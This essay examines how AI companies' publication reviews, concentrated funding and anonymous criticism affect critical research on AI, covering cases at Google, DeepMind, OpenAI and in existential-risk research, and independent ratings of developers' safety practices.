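Research on peer review can't detect a company's refusals to clear papers. Suppose a company's staff write 100 papers that flatter its products and 100 equally good ones that criticise them. The company clears 80 of the flattering papers and 40 of the critical ones, and a conference then accepts a quarter of each, or 20 flattering papers and 10 critical ones. Readers would see twice as many flattering papers as critical ones, but even a complete audit of the conference would find no bias, because it accepted both kinds at the same rate.

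### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a 12-person AI ethics team at Google. They and five others, including Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote a paper about large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of writing. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) urged developers to weigh the environmental and financial costs first, to document their training data and to explore research directions other than ever larger models. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings together words from its training data without reference to meaning. The paper was a survey with no new experiments, but it criticised a technology central to Google's research.

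Five of the seven authors worked at Google. Google staff who supported Gebru said that a specialist and her manager approved the paper in September (VentureBeat, 2020). The authors submitted it in October to FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. About six weeks later, a senior manager told Gebru to retract it by 27 November. In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a talk about the paper and its history, Bender (2022) says that Google offered the alternative of removing its employees' names.

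Dean gave two reasons for the decision. He said that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline and submitted it without waiting for feedback, and that the paper ignored relevant research, such as work showing that newer models were much more energy-efficient and work on reducing bias. He also said that the authors had received feedback explaining this. Gebru said that a manager could read the criticisms to her from a confidential document, but that she could not learn who had written them and that nobody answered her detailed reply.

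Gebru then sent colleagues an angry email about the paper and about Google's treatment of women and minorities, and separately told managers the conditions on which she would stay. Google said it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), she had asked to negotiate a last date when she returned from holiday, but lost access to her work email before then. The dispute over her departure is partly separate from the one over the paper, since the order to retract came before her email.

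Google's complaint about lateness is weak. According to Vice, staff who examined internal records said that most reviews took place just before the deadline and 41% after it. These staff supported Gebru, and outsiders can't check their figures. But if the figures are roughly right, Google did not usually stop papers for breaking its two-week rule.

The complaint about missing research may well have been fair, but authors can fix such omissions. The final version was not due until 22 January 2021, eight weeks after Google's deadline for withdrawing the paper. According to the staff letter, the authors had no chance to revise it. Removing the Google employees' names would have protected Google from being associated with the paper, whether managers thought it poor or disliked its message, but it would not have added the missing references.

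The outside reviewers disagreed with Google about the paper's quality. Bender says that FAccT's main reviews were complete before the story reached the press, so the reviewers did not know about the dispute or, officially, who the authors were. The conference announced its acceptances on 22 December. Acceptance does not prove that the survey was balanced. Reviewers at a conference on fairness may be sympathetic to criticism of large companies, and Google may have a higher standard than a conference. But the acceptance makes it hard to believe that the paper was too weak to publish even with revisions, and a wish to protect Google's reputation seems the better explanation for the order to retract it.

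The published paper lists only four authors, one of them under the thinly disguised name "Shmargaret Shmitchell", because Google still did not allow its employees' names to appear. Anyone who judged the openness of Google's research by counting critical papers under its name would therefore miss this one, which its staff helped write. The paper was published partly because it had authors outside the company and was already under review when Google objected. The public would probably never have learned of a paper written entirely by employees and stopped a few weeks earlier.

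Some computer scientists responded by refusing to review any papers from Google. This put pressure on the company, which contributed more to AI conferences than any other, but it also penalised Google researchers who had no part in the decision, including those whose work was critical of the company.

### Changes to other papers at Google

Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review, but found that Google had asked authors to soften three other papers. The sensitive topics included China, Iran, the oil industry and COVID-19, which Google is very unlikely to have listed out of concern about criticism of its software. They also included self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and any study of bias in Google's own services.

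One paper was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and added that this did not mean hiding "the real challenges". The authors then removed every reference to Google's products. In the draft, they had expressed concern that these systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. In the published version, the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". A manager who wanted more accurate research would have asked for evidence rather than a positive tone. Reuters had the instruction and both versions of the text, so this case is better evidence about motive than anything in Gebru's.

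Another paper softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after a request from company reviewers, according to a single unnamed source.

The last of the three showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a *Harry Potter* novel. Clearing it took more than 100 emails. The authors removed a passage saying that such disclosures could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. One author, Nicholas Carlini, later helped write the critique of the award-winning privacy paper. In a February 2021 email to hundreds of colleagues, quoted in BusinessLive's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), he described "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. He objected that a lawyer could make academics replace words such as "concern" and "worrying" with nicer ones. He called these "negative-to-neutral"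 swaps, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work*.

Lawyers had a reasonable case for cutting the legal passage, since computer scientists are not experts on copyright and a company's own paper could be used against it in court. They had a weaker case for changing "worrying", an opinion the authors were qualified to hold. Clearance changed how alarming the paper sounded more than what it reported, and the main finding stayed in even though it was unflattering to a company that builds language models.

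Resistance could also begin before a draft existed. BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* describes a long conflict with Waymo, Google's sister company, over the ethics team's plan to study whether self-driving cars detected pedestrians of all skin tones equally well.

Google declined to comment on the Reuters report. Dean had said earlier that month that the company supported research on AI ethics and was improving its review process, and that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. Three softened papers are a small number by comparison, but Reuters found them through leaks, and nobody outside Google knows how many others there were.

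In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too. It said she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data from its network, according to Fortune (2021). The head of the research division acknowledged that Gebru's case "should have been handled with more sensitivity". At a staff meeting that month, executives promised to change the review procedures before July, as The Star (2021) reported from a recording that Reuters heard.

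### Embargoes at Google DeepMind

In 2023 Google merged its AI research group Google Brain with DeepMind. Two years later the *Financial Times* reported that the combined lab, Google DeepMind, had made it harder to publish. The newspaper's sources, seven current and former scientists, said the stricter vetting was meant to protect the company's lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

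Google DeepMind could hold strategically important papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, for six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company refused to release some papers, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. The company also blocked some papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid appearing hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as the competitor with those weaknesses.

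DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. It acknowledged that the policy had changed.

Protecting trade secrets explains much of this. A company that publishes a better training method gives it to its competitors, and a six-month delay lets the company use the method first. But this doesn't explain why DeepMind would hold back an unflattering comparison between models that anyone can use, since the comparison need not disclose how Gemini works and competitors could run it themselves. If the sources described these cases accurately, DeepMind was more likely protecting its reputation.

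The embargo could serve either purpose. AI companies replace their models so often that a weakness reported six months late may concern a version few people still use. The company can then say the problem is out of date, even if nobody has checked whether the new version also has it.

Blocking papers about a competitor's flaws is harder to classify. It protects the competitor's reputation more than Google's, though Google might hope to avoid retaliation. A short delay would be justified if it gave the competitor time to fix a security flaw before attackers could read about it, but a permanent block would leave the competitor's customers unaware of the risk.

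The evidence is thinner than for Google in 2020. Seven people gave the newspaper similar accounts, so it is unlikely that a single disgruntled employee invented them, but the accounts include no drafts or emails showing why a given paper was stopped. Some of the sources had left, and one said that being unable to publish was "a career killer for a researcher". The sources knew the rules directly, but they also had a personal reason to resent them.

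DeepMind may since have lost some staff because of the policy, but the evidence is weak. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki Data, which compiled these figures, thought the publication rules had made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to do research. But the staff whom Nolan interviewed mostly talked about money, morale and Google's position in the AI race.

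According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, other companies are also keeping research private that they might once have shared, which slows the spread of ideas between them. This secrecy may keep critical research from being published even when nobody objects to the criticism, because a study of a model's faults often has to describe how the model works.

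### Economic research at OpenAI

In September 2025 Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team. He wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. *WIRED* reported the message that December. Four sources told the magazine that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about economic harm, such as lost jobs, and that at least one other member of the team had left. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises their account and OpenAI's response.

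OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team studied both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause. Even if this is true, it doesn't rule out suppression, because a team can publish more papers than before and still hold back unwelcome ones.

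OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that as the leading company putting AI into the world it was "expected to take agency for the outcomes". A company should try to solve the problems it causes, but if this means that researchers can't report a harm until the company has a response to it, some harms will go unreported for a long time. Dean had similarly complained that Gebru's paper dwelt on harms without discussing efforts to address them, and the ICML reviewer whom Bowers quotes wanted the paper to propose a remedy as well as report a failure.

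Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane manages OpenAI's relations with governments and the public, so the economists worked under someone with a professional interest in how their findings would sound. This is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that Lehane interfered with any paper. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo names a study that OpenAI blocked or altered, which makes this the hardest of the three episodes to assess.

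Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had helped write several versions of its publication rules. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, published in October 2024, he wrote that people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He thought some constraints were reasonable in industry, but "for me the constraints have become too much". He gave several reasons for leaving, including a wish to be less biased about the company, and said he could not tell which mattered most, although Gizmodo presents the constraints as the reason he left.

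A company can also discourage criticism outside its clearance process. Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised the company. An employee who heard about this would have had good reason to be careful, regardless of the written policy.

### Unwelcome findings that companies released

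AI companies publish some work that seems to go against their interests. In the same week as the *Financial Times* report, Google DeepMind released a 145-page paper warning that human-level AI might arrive by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity" (Fortune, 2025). This suggests that the company does not suppress all bad news about AI.

But the warning was about future systems from any developer, and it included no claim that Gemini was worse than a competitor's model or that DeepMind had been careless. Such warnings can help a company by making its technology seem powerful and the company seem responsible. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused OpenAI's competitor Anthropic of using them to get regulation that suited it. Whether or not he was right, publishing a general warning about AI is weak evidence that a company would publish a specific fault in its own product.

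OpenAI's 2026 study of employment, *The AI jobs transition framework*, is a somewhat better test. The company's economists tried to identify which jobs AI was likely to disrupt soon. They put 18% of jobs at high near-term risk, according to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. *WIRED*'s sources had said the company had become reluctant to release findings of this kind, so either the reluctance had limits or the bad publicity had reduced it.

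The study was also reassuring in places. Morningstar reported that the economists considered reorganisation or expansion of affected jobs more likely than outright losses. That may be correct, but outsiders haven't seen earlier drafts, so they can't tell whether the economists reached this balance themselves or during clearance. OpenAI's *The "How" and "Why"* lists layoffs among the team's subjects and explains how the team chooses what to study, but not who approves the results.

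The paper on language models that leak their training data is the strongest example. It reported a concrete fault in a technology Google was building, and Google released the paper, but only after the lawyers' changes.

### Telling the motives apart

Secrecy, protection of reputation and quality control can all keep a paper from appearing, and outsiders see the same thing in each case. But they should lead a company to treat different papers differently:

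| Draft paper | If the motive is secrecy | If the motive is reputation | If the motive is quality control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and flattering, reveals a valuable method | Delay or stop | Release | Release |
| Sound and critical, reveals no secrets | Release | Soften or stop | Release |
| Weak and flattering, reveals no secrets | Release | Release | Revise or stop |

Companies will have all these motives at once, sometimes about the same paper. But the table shows why the papers that caused public disputes can't settle the question alone. Dean's explanation implies that Google would also have stopped a paper that praised large language models and ignored research on their harms. Checking this would require the favorable papers from the same period and the comments Google's reviewers made on them.

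The most useful record would be a complete log of drafts, with the date of each decision, who objected and the reasons they gave at the time. Reasons written before a dispute becomes public are more reliable than a statement written afterwards. The log should include every version of each paper, to show whether a reviewer asked for a missing reference or for softer wording. For embargoed papers, it should also show whether the company released them when the six-month embargo ended, and whether the authors had to change anything first.

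Independent researchers could grade the original drafts for quality without knowing what the company had decided. If the company cleared 90% of flattering papers and only 70% of equally good critical ones, about 62 papers of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Google had more than 1,000 research projects in a year, so a single company's records might be enough. The company would not have to publish the drafts, because auditors could read them in confidence and report only the totals. The auditors would need to secure the right to publish their findings before they started, as outside assessors of AI developers also do.

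A log of drafts would still miss studies that nobody wrote. Google's rules required researchers to consult lawyers and public relations staff before starting on a sensitive topic, and the dispute with Waymo was over a plan rather than a draft. An auditor would therefore also need to see refused proposals and interview staff about studies they never proposed, because a researcher who has watched a colleague exchange 100 emails over one paper may choose a different subject.

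## The "Democratising Risk" dispute among researchers of existential risk

University researchers don't usually need an employer's permission to publish, but colleagues who depend on the same donors may still urge them not to. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp reported that this had happened to them when they criticised their own field, the study of existential risk.

Researchers of existential risk study how humanity might go extinct or suffer a catastrophe from which it never recovers, and how to prevent these outcomes. Many of them work on risks from advanced AI, so the field overlaps with AI safety research. It also has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

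Much of the field's funding came from a few very rich donors. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) noted that Open Philanthropy, founded by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given $196 million to work on risks from AI, $99 million to biosecurity and $37 million to other work on global catastrophes. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy. Kemp worked at a similar centre in Cambridge that the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn had helped to found.

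Researchers published this work in journals, popular books and reports, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion website. They reviewed it through journals and by commenting on each other's drafts. An author could therefore publish without an editor's approval, but the colleagues who read a draft might also have a say in the author's next job or grant.

### The case against the field's methods

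Cremer and Kemp called the field's dominant school the "techno-utopian approach". They traced it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the institute where Cremer worked. They described it as a combination of three beliefs:

- Transhumanists think it would be good for humans to become, or create, beings with much longer and richer lives.
- Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible in the universe, so they count an extra happy life as a gain whoever lives it.
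- Strong longtermists think that, at least in some decisions, we should choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

Together these beliefs make the future extremely important. By one low estimate, 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. On that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today.

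Cremer and Kemp argued that few people hold these beliefs, and that researchers had mixed them into what looked like neutral analysis of risk. Bostrom's original definition of existential catastrophe, for example, covers a nuclear war that kills everyone, but also a future in which humanity lives fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp did not try to prove the beliefs false.

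Later definitions refer more vaguely to the loss of humanity's "potential". The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp objected that nobody can identify threats to this potential before deciding what it is. They accepted that most people would want to avoid extinction, so their objection applies mainly to futures in which people survive.

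Cremer and Kemp also thought the approach led to risky advice. Ord considered AI the largest source of existential risk this century, but recommended research into making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development. They wanted researchers to study catastrophes separately from the question of which futures are good, and the public to help decide which risks to take.

### Cremer's account of the drafting

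In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described how the paper came about. The published version was the 28th. More than 20 people had read drafts, and the authors had picked about half of these readers because they expected them to disagree. Cremer wrote that many readers had argued fairly and improved the paper, but that others had accused the pair of poor scholarship or bad intentions.

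Some readers of "Democratising Risk" said that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or was not dominant, and that the movement already welcomed criticism. According to Cremer, the same people then tried to stop the paper from being published, largely because they feared it would offend donors. Colleagues, often senior ones, warned in private that criticising the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy.

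Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." In the discussion that followed, the pair said they had asked for evidence and found the arguments unconvincing. One of them said their own experience with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite.

By her account, the two authors lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements over the paper. Others thanked them privately but did not want to be publicly associated with it. She also thought readers had demanded far more proof from this paper than from work closer to the field's usual views.

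Outsiders can't check most of this, because Cremer protected the privacy of the people who had advised her. Her account is reasonable evidence that some colleagues feared for their funding, especially as she admitted that their fears might be groundless. It is weaker evidence of a double standard, since nobody gave the same readers an equally ambitious paper that supported the field. Her post reports warnings about funding, but not the loss of a grant. No journal blocked the paper, because it appeared online as a preprint.

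### What funders and other readers replied

Several people who made funding decisions replied to Cremer's post. The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, said he was sorry about what the pair had gone through and offered to help fund detailed critiques of the movement's ideas. A commenter writing on behalf of Open Philanthropy was glad the pair had published the paper and said that whoever had warned them did not speak for the organisation. The head of another fund also wanted to pay for such critiques.

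Other readers thought the paper had met resistance because it was poorly argued. A commenter, Rubi, complained that it covered too much and often asserted a problem without giving the obvious reply. For example, it questioned whether speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones was more practical than banning the dangerous ones, but did not present the case that it was. The authors answered that they had meant to list open questions, as in a research agenda, and that nobody expected the field's standard works to address every objection.

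Several readers also objected to how "Democratising Risk" treated an essay by Bostrom. Bostrom had argued that *if* new technology makes the destruction of civilisation very likely, extreme surveillance may be one of the few ways to prevent it. He had also discussed how governments could abuse such surveillance. The paper's main text leaves out the condition and presents this as an argument that such surveillance is needed. Cremer replied that Bostrom had published the essay in a policy journal and promoted it in popular interviews, so what mattered was how readers would understand it. That is a good reason to criticise Bostrom's presentation, but not to omit the condition. Adding a sentence would have fixed the omission, so it does not justify trying to stop the paper.

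The complaints about quality may have been more justified for earlier drafts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had called the paper polemical according to its authors, said he had not read the final version and imagined it was much better than the draft he had seen. Someone who advised against publishing a bad draft may have been right at the time, even if the final paper deserved to be published.

The earliest draft of "Democratising Risk" had a different co-author, Émile Torres, who became a fierce public critic of longtermism. When this became known, one commenter called the omission deceptive and suggested that hostility to Torres might explain the paper's reception. Cremer replied that the authors had parted with Torres because they wanted a different tone and content, and that they had rewritten the paper completely. She also said that the people whose reactions she had described didn't know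 Torres had been involved, which, if true, means that hostility to Torres cannot have caused those reactions.

### Paying for criticism

In June 2022 the movement offered prizes for criticism of itself. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) set aside $100,000 and asked judges to reward entries that had changed their minds about something important. Entrants could remain anonymous, and judges with a conflict of interest were to withdraw from the decision. Cremer and Kemp had credited one of the organisers, Joshua Teperowski Monrad, with a point in their paper.

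The contest drew 341 entries, and the judges gave $120,000 to 31 of them. The top prizes went to two linked analyses of how the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates cost-effectiveness, a review of an influential forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, and an essay on the ethics of creating new people. One runner-up argued that the $200 million Open Philanthropy spent on criminal justice reform would have done more good in global health. The judges gave an honourable mention to *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, which faulted the contest for its unspoken assumptions.

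This is strong evidence that the movement did not simply punish criticism. But in the rules, Vaintrob and colleagues preferred criticism that focused on a few arguments and recommended a specific, realistic change. "Democratising Risk" was too old to enter, but it would have done badly on focus. One judge suspected that the entries that examined the movement's foundations most deeply were the least likely to offer clear recommendations, perhaps because doing both takes so much work.

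The prize money came from a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. One entry warned that the movement's reliance on money from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a conflict of interest. It won nothing, although one judge publicly listed it among the entries worth reading. FTX collapsed in November 2022, a few weeks after the organisers announced the results. The entry's failure to win does not show that the judges protected their donor, since 310 entries won nothing and the judge who praised this one did not agree with all of it.

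Critics may also have been repeating one another. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge who had read 170 entries reported finding dozens of new points, but wrote that most people made the same points, some of which went back to 2011. The judge could not tell whether this was because the movement ignored its critics or because the critics had not read earlier discussions.

Cremer returned to the dispute in the *Vox* article *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), recalling that by 2021 she and Kemp had thought that much of the field's methodology "made no sense", which is blunter than anything in their paper. She and Kemp discussed reforms to make the movement less centralised in a February 2023 interview with the podcast Critiques of EA. Cremer, commenting on the forum as CarlaZoeC, complained that MacAskill had admitted only after FTX's collapse that it had been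 wrong to give such reforms a low priority, though she did not think he alone was at fault.

*EA is very open to some kinds of critique* cites Cremer's case to argue that the movement welcomes specific criticism but resists criticism of its basic beliefs and power structures. The contest partly supports this. GiveWell accepted that one critique of its deworming estimates was partly right, and said that making the change earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants. Cremer's proposals had no such quick effect. But GiveWell could correct its own estimate, whereas it was unclear who could break up the big funding bodies, as she proposed, since most were private foundations.

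### Anonymous critiques of AI safety organisations

In 2023 a group using the name Omega began publishing critiques of AI safety organisations on the same forum. Its main authors were an AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a colleague without a technical background. They chose organisations that had received more than $10 million a year and little outside evaluation.

Omega's first critique was of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had received about $21 million, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy. Omega argued that Redwood had published too little for the money and employed too few experienced machine learning researchers. It also reported close personal ties between Redwood's leaders and Open Philanthropy's staff, and questioned whether the funder could judge Redwood impartially.

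Omega sent Redwood a draft and made corrections before publishing. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, replied that Omega's method would make any ambitious research programme look bad in its early years. He also defended the ability of one of Redwood's leaders, and some of Omega's contributors changed their minds about that person. Omega kept a public log of its corrections and removed one complaint after learning the incident had happened elsewhere. These changes did not require the months of correspondence that critics of journal articles often face.

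The authors stayed anonymous because they thought signing the critiques would be professionally unwise. Some of their claims rested on private conversations or on things they had seen themselves, and they often could not say which without revealing who they were. Readers therefore had to trust people whose record and interests they did not know. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply on the forum, accepted that anonymity can be useful for whistleblowing. But it argued that people accused of poor research or bad character generally have a right to face their accuser, and that anonymous accusations of this kind are obviously open to abuse. Omega reduced the risk by showing its drafts to the organisations, which could point out errors, but readers still could not tell whether the authors had something to gain.

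Publishing criticism anonymously could also be painful. In *Omega's Shortform*, the non-technical author wrote that the response to the second critique, of the AI safety company Conjecture, had been hard to take, and that commenters might have phrased things differently if they had known who the authors were. Other readers were encouraging, including one who strongly disagreed with both critiques but offered to help with the next.

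The contest gives a little more evidence about who feels able to criticise under their own name. Two of the three runners-up that criticised particular organisations had anonymous authors, even though the organisers were paying for criticism. Critics seem to have worried more about naming an organisation than about disputing an idea, but three entries are far too few for a general conclusion, and people also use pseudonyms for other reasons.

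### How a few funders can discourage criticism

A funder can discourage criticism without rejecting anyone's application, because researchers act on what they think the funder might do. Suppose a researcher believes that any one funder has a 10% chance of holding a critique against its author. If only one funder supports the field, the researcher's risk of losing all support is 10%. With three funders who decide independently, that risk is 0.1%, but if the other two follow the first one's judgment, it is still 10%.

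Funders in this movement sometimes followed each other. Michael Plant, a researcher on well-being, wrote under Cremer's post that GiveWell had spent about six years mostly dismissing the case for measuring happiness, and that other people kept asking what GiveWell thought before taking it seriously. An Open Philanthropy researcher replied that they had examined the subject in 2015 and found the studies weak. Critics may therefore feel ignored when others have considered their case and disagreed without explaining why.

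The head of an institute has even more reason for caution than a critique's author. If 20 people, including the author, depend on one grant, a 2% chance of losing it means an expected loss of 0.4 jobs, and the author bears only a twentieth of that loss. A director could therefore advise against publication to protect the staff, while believing that the donor would probably not mind. This would explain how Cremer could receive warnings that the funders disowned.

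The funders' public assurances were useful because anyone they later turned down could quote them. Open Philanthropy went further in 2023 by holding a contest for work that might change its views on AI, which attracted 135 entries. But a prize for one essay doesn't replace a salary, and researchers also look at who gets long-term grants. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* points out that few deep critics seem to receive them, and that the grantmakers have similar backgrounds and opinions. Without seeing the applications, nobody can tell whether such critics were refused, proposed weaker projects or never applied.

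Donors can also become more cautious after researchers have come to depend on them. In an interview introduced in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), Habryka, of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, claims that Moskovitz grew more worried about reputation around 2023 or early 2024. He says Open Philanthropy could then fund a project only if it was *obviously* safe for the donor's reputation. If this is right, staff who sincerely welcomed criticism might still have had to turn down a controversial critic. But this is one person's account of a funder's private decisions, and it concerns reputation in general, not criticism of the funder.

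Self-censorship is hard to study because it leaves no rejected manuscripts, which is also what one would expect if nobody censored themselves. An anonymous survey could ask researchers whether they had abandoned or softened a critique in the past few years, what they feared, and whether anybody had warned them. It would need separate questions about fear of a funder and fear of losing access to a company's AI systems. As with a company's drafts, old grant applications could be graded blind, to test whether fear of funders was justified. The grades would show whether funders had supported critics less often than other researchers with equally good proposals.

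## Independent assessments of AI developers' safety practices

Judging how safely a company develops AI is harder than criticising existential risk research, which critics could read for themselves. The company holds most of the evidence and may employ some of the people who would referee the resulting paper.

An independent assessment is a study of a developer's safety practices by people the developer does not employ. Most assessors rely on public documents and questionnaires. In late 2026, two developers agreed to let a few assessors work inside their offices, on terms that restrict what the assessors can publish.

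### Scores for disclosure

A foundation model is a large AI model that can serve as the basis for many products. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the companies that build these models on how much they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including tests for risks; and 36 cover its use after release.

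The index measures openness rather than safety, so a company that tests its models carefully but keeps the results secret gets a low score. But outsiders can't check safety practices that a company doesn't disclose.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scores 13 companies, after its team contacted 23. Seven of the 13 wrote reports on their own practices, and the team compiled reports on the other six. It used AI agents to search for information and checked their findings by hand. It also gave companies a chance to clarify their practices and disclose more.

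Companies scored an average of 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues interpret the fall since 2024 as a loss of transparency, but they had changed many of the indicators and added companies, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. At least some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much energy and computing power it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it didn't.

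The three highest-scoring companies all wrote their own reports and the three lowest did not, and the team acknowledges that scores depend considerably on the effort companies put in. This would be a serious flaw in an index of safety, because completing a report doesn't make a company safer. It is less of a problem for this index, which is partly meant to encourage disclosure. In the 2024 edition, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

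All three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index passed peer review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which also selects papers for the NeurIPS reproducibility track. The team released the first edition in October 2023, and the journal published it in February 2025 as *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The journal published *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) the same year and the third edition (Wan and colleagues, 2026) the year after. Slow reviewers or a late submission could explain the first edition's 16-month gap between release and publication.

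These acceptances show that a paper giving most large developers low marks can pass review at a respected journal. They are weak evidence about how other critics fare, because all three papers came from largely the same team, with well-known members at prestigious universities. Conference reviewers who wanted a new method might also have responded less favorably to the third annual edition of an index.

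### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to grade safety itself. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute's staff collected evidence about nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew about.

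The experts graded against absolute standards instead of ranking the companies, but each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
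|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

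The five companies that answered the survey averaged 1.83, and the four that did not averaged 0.58. Every company that answered scored higher than every company that didn't, though Z.ai scored only slightly higher than Alibaba Cloud. Careful companies may be more willing to respond, but responses also give the experts more to credit, and answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. xAI returned no survey for the first time since the original edition, and its grade fell from a D to an F, so it is hard to tell how much its practices had worsened.

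The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't always distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. It also can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. A company that overstated its precautions could therefore get a better grade than one that described the same precautions honestly.

The number of companies taking part has not grown. Five of eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition, according to the institute's announcement of that edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

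The leading companies were also criticised. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The experts also thought that Meta had undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising the company.

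The institute published the index itself. The seven experts reviewed the companies, which is different from having other researchers review the experts' method. Their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed, and with so few graders, one outlying grade can change a company's result. If four experts gave a company a C in some domain and a fifth gave it an F, its average would fall from 2.0 to 1.6, roughly a C minus.

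### Grading policies and promises

Other assessors grade the companies' frontier safety frameworks, which are written plans for testing, monitoring and controlling their most capable models. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

The preprint *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The standard is this high because the public may expect as much assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. A developer could be excused for not giving a probability, since nobody has data on advanced AI comparable to the decades of accident data that airlines use to calculate risks. It should still say who has the authority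 to stop a release, which doesn't require such data.

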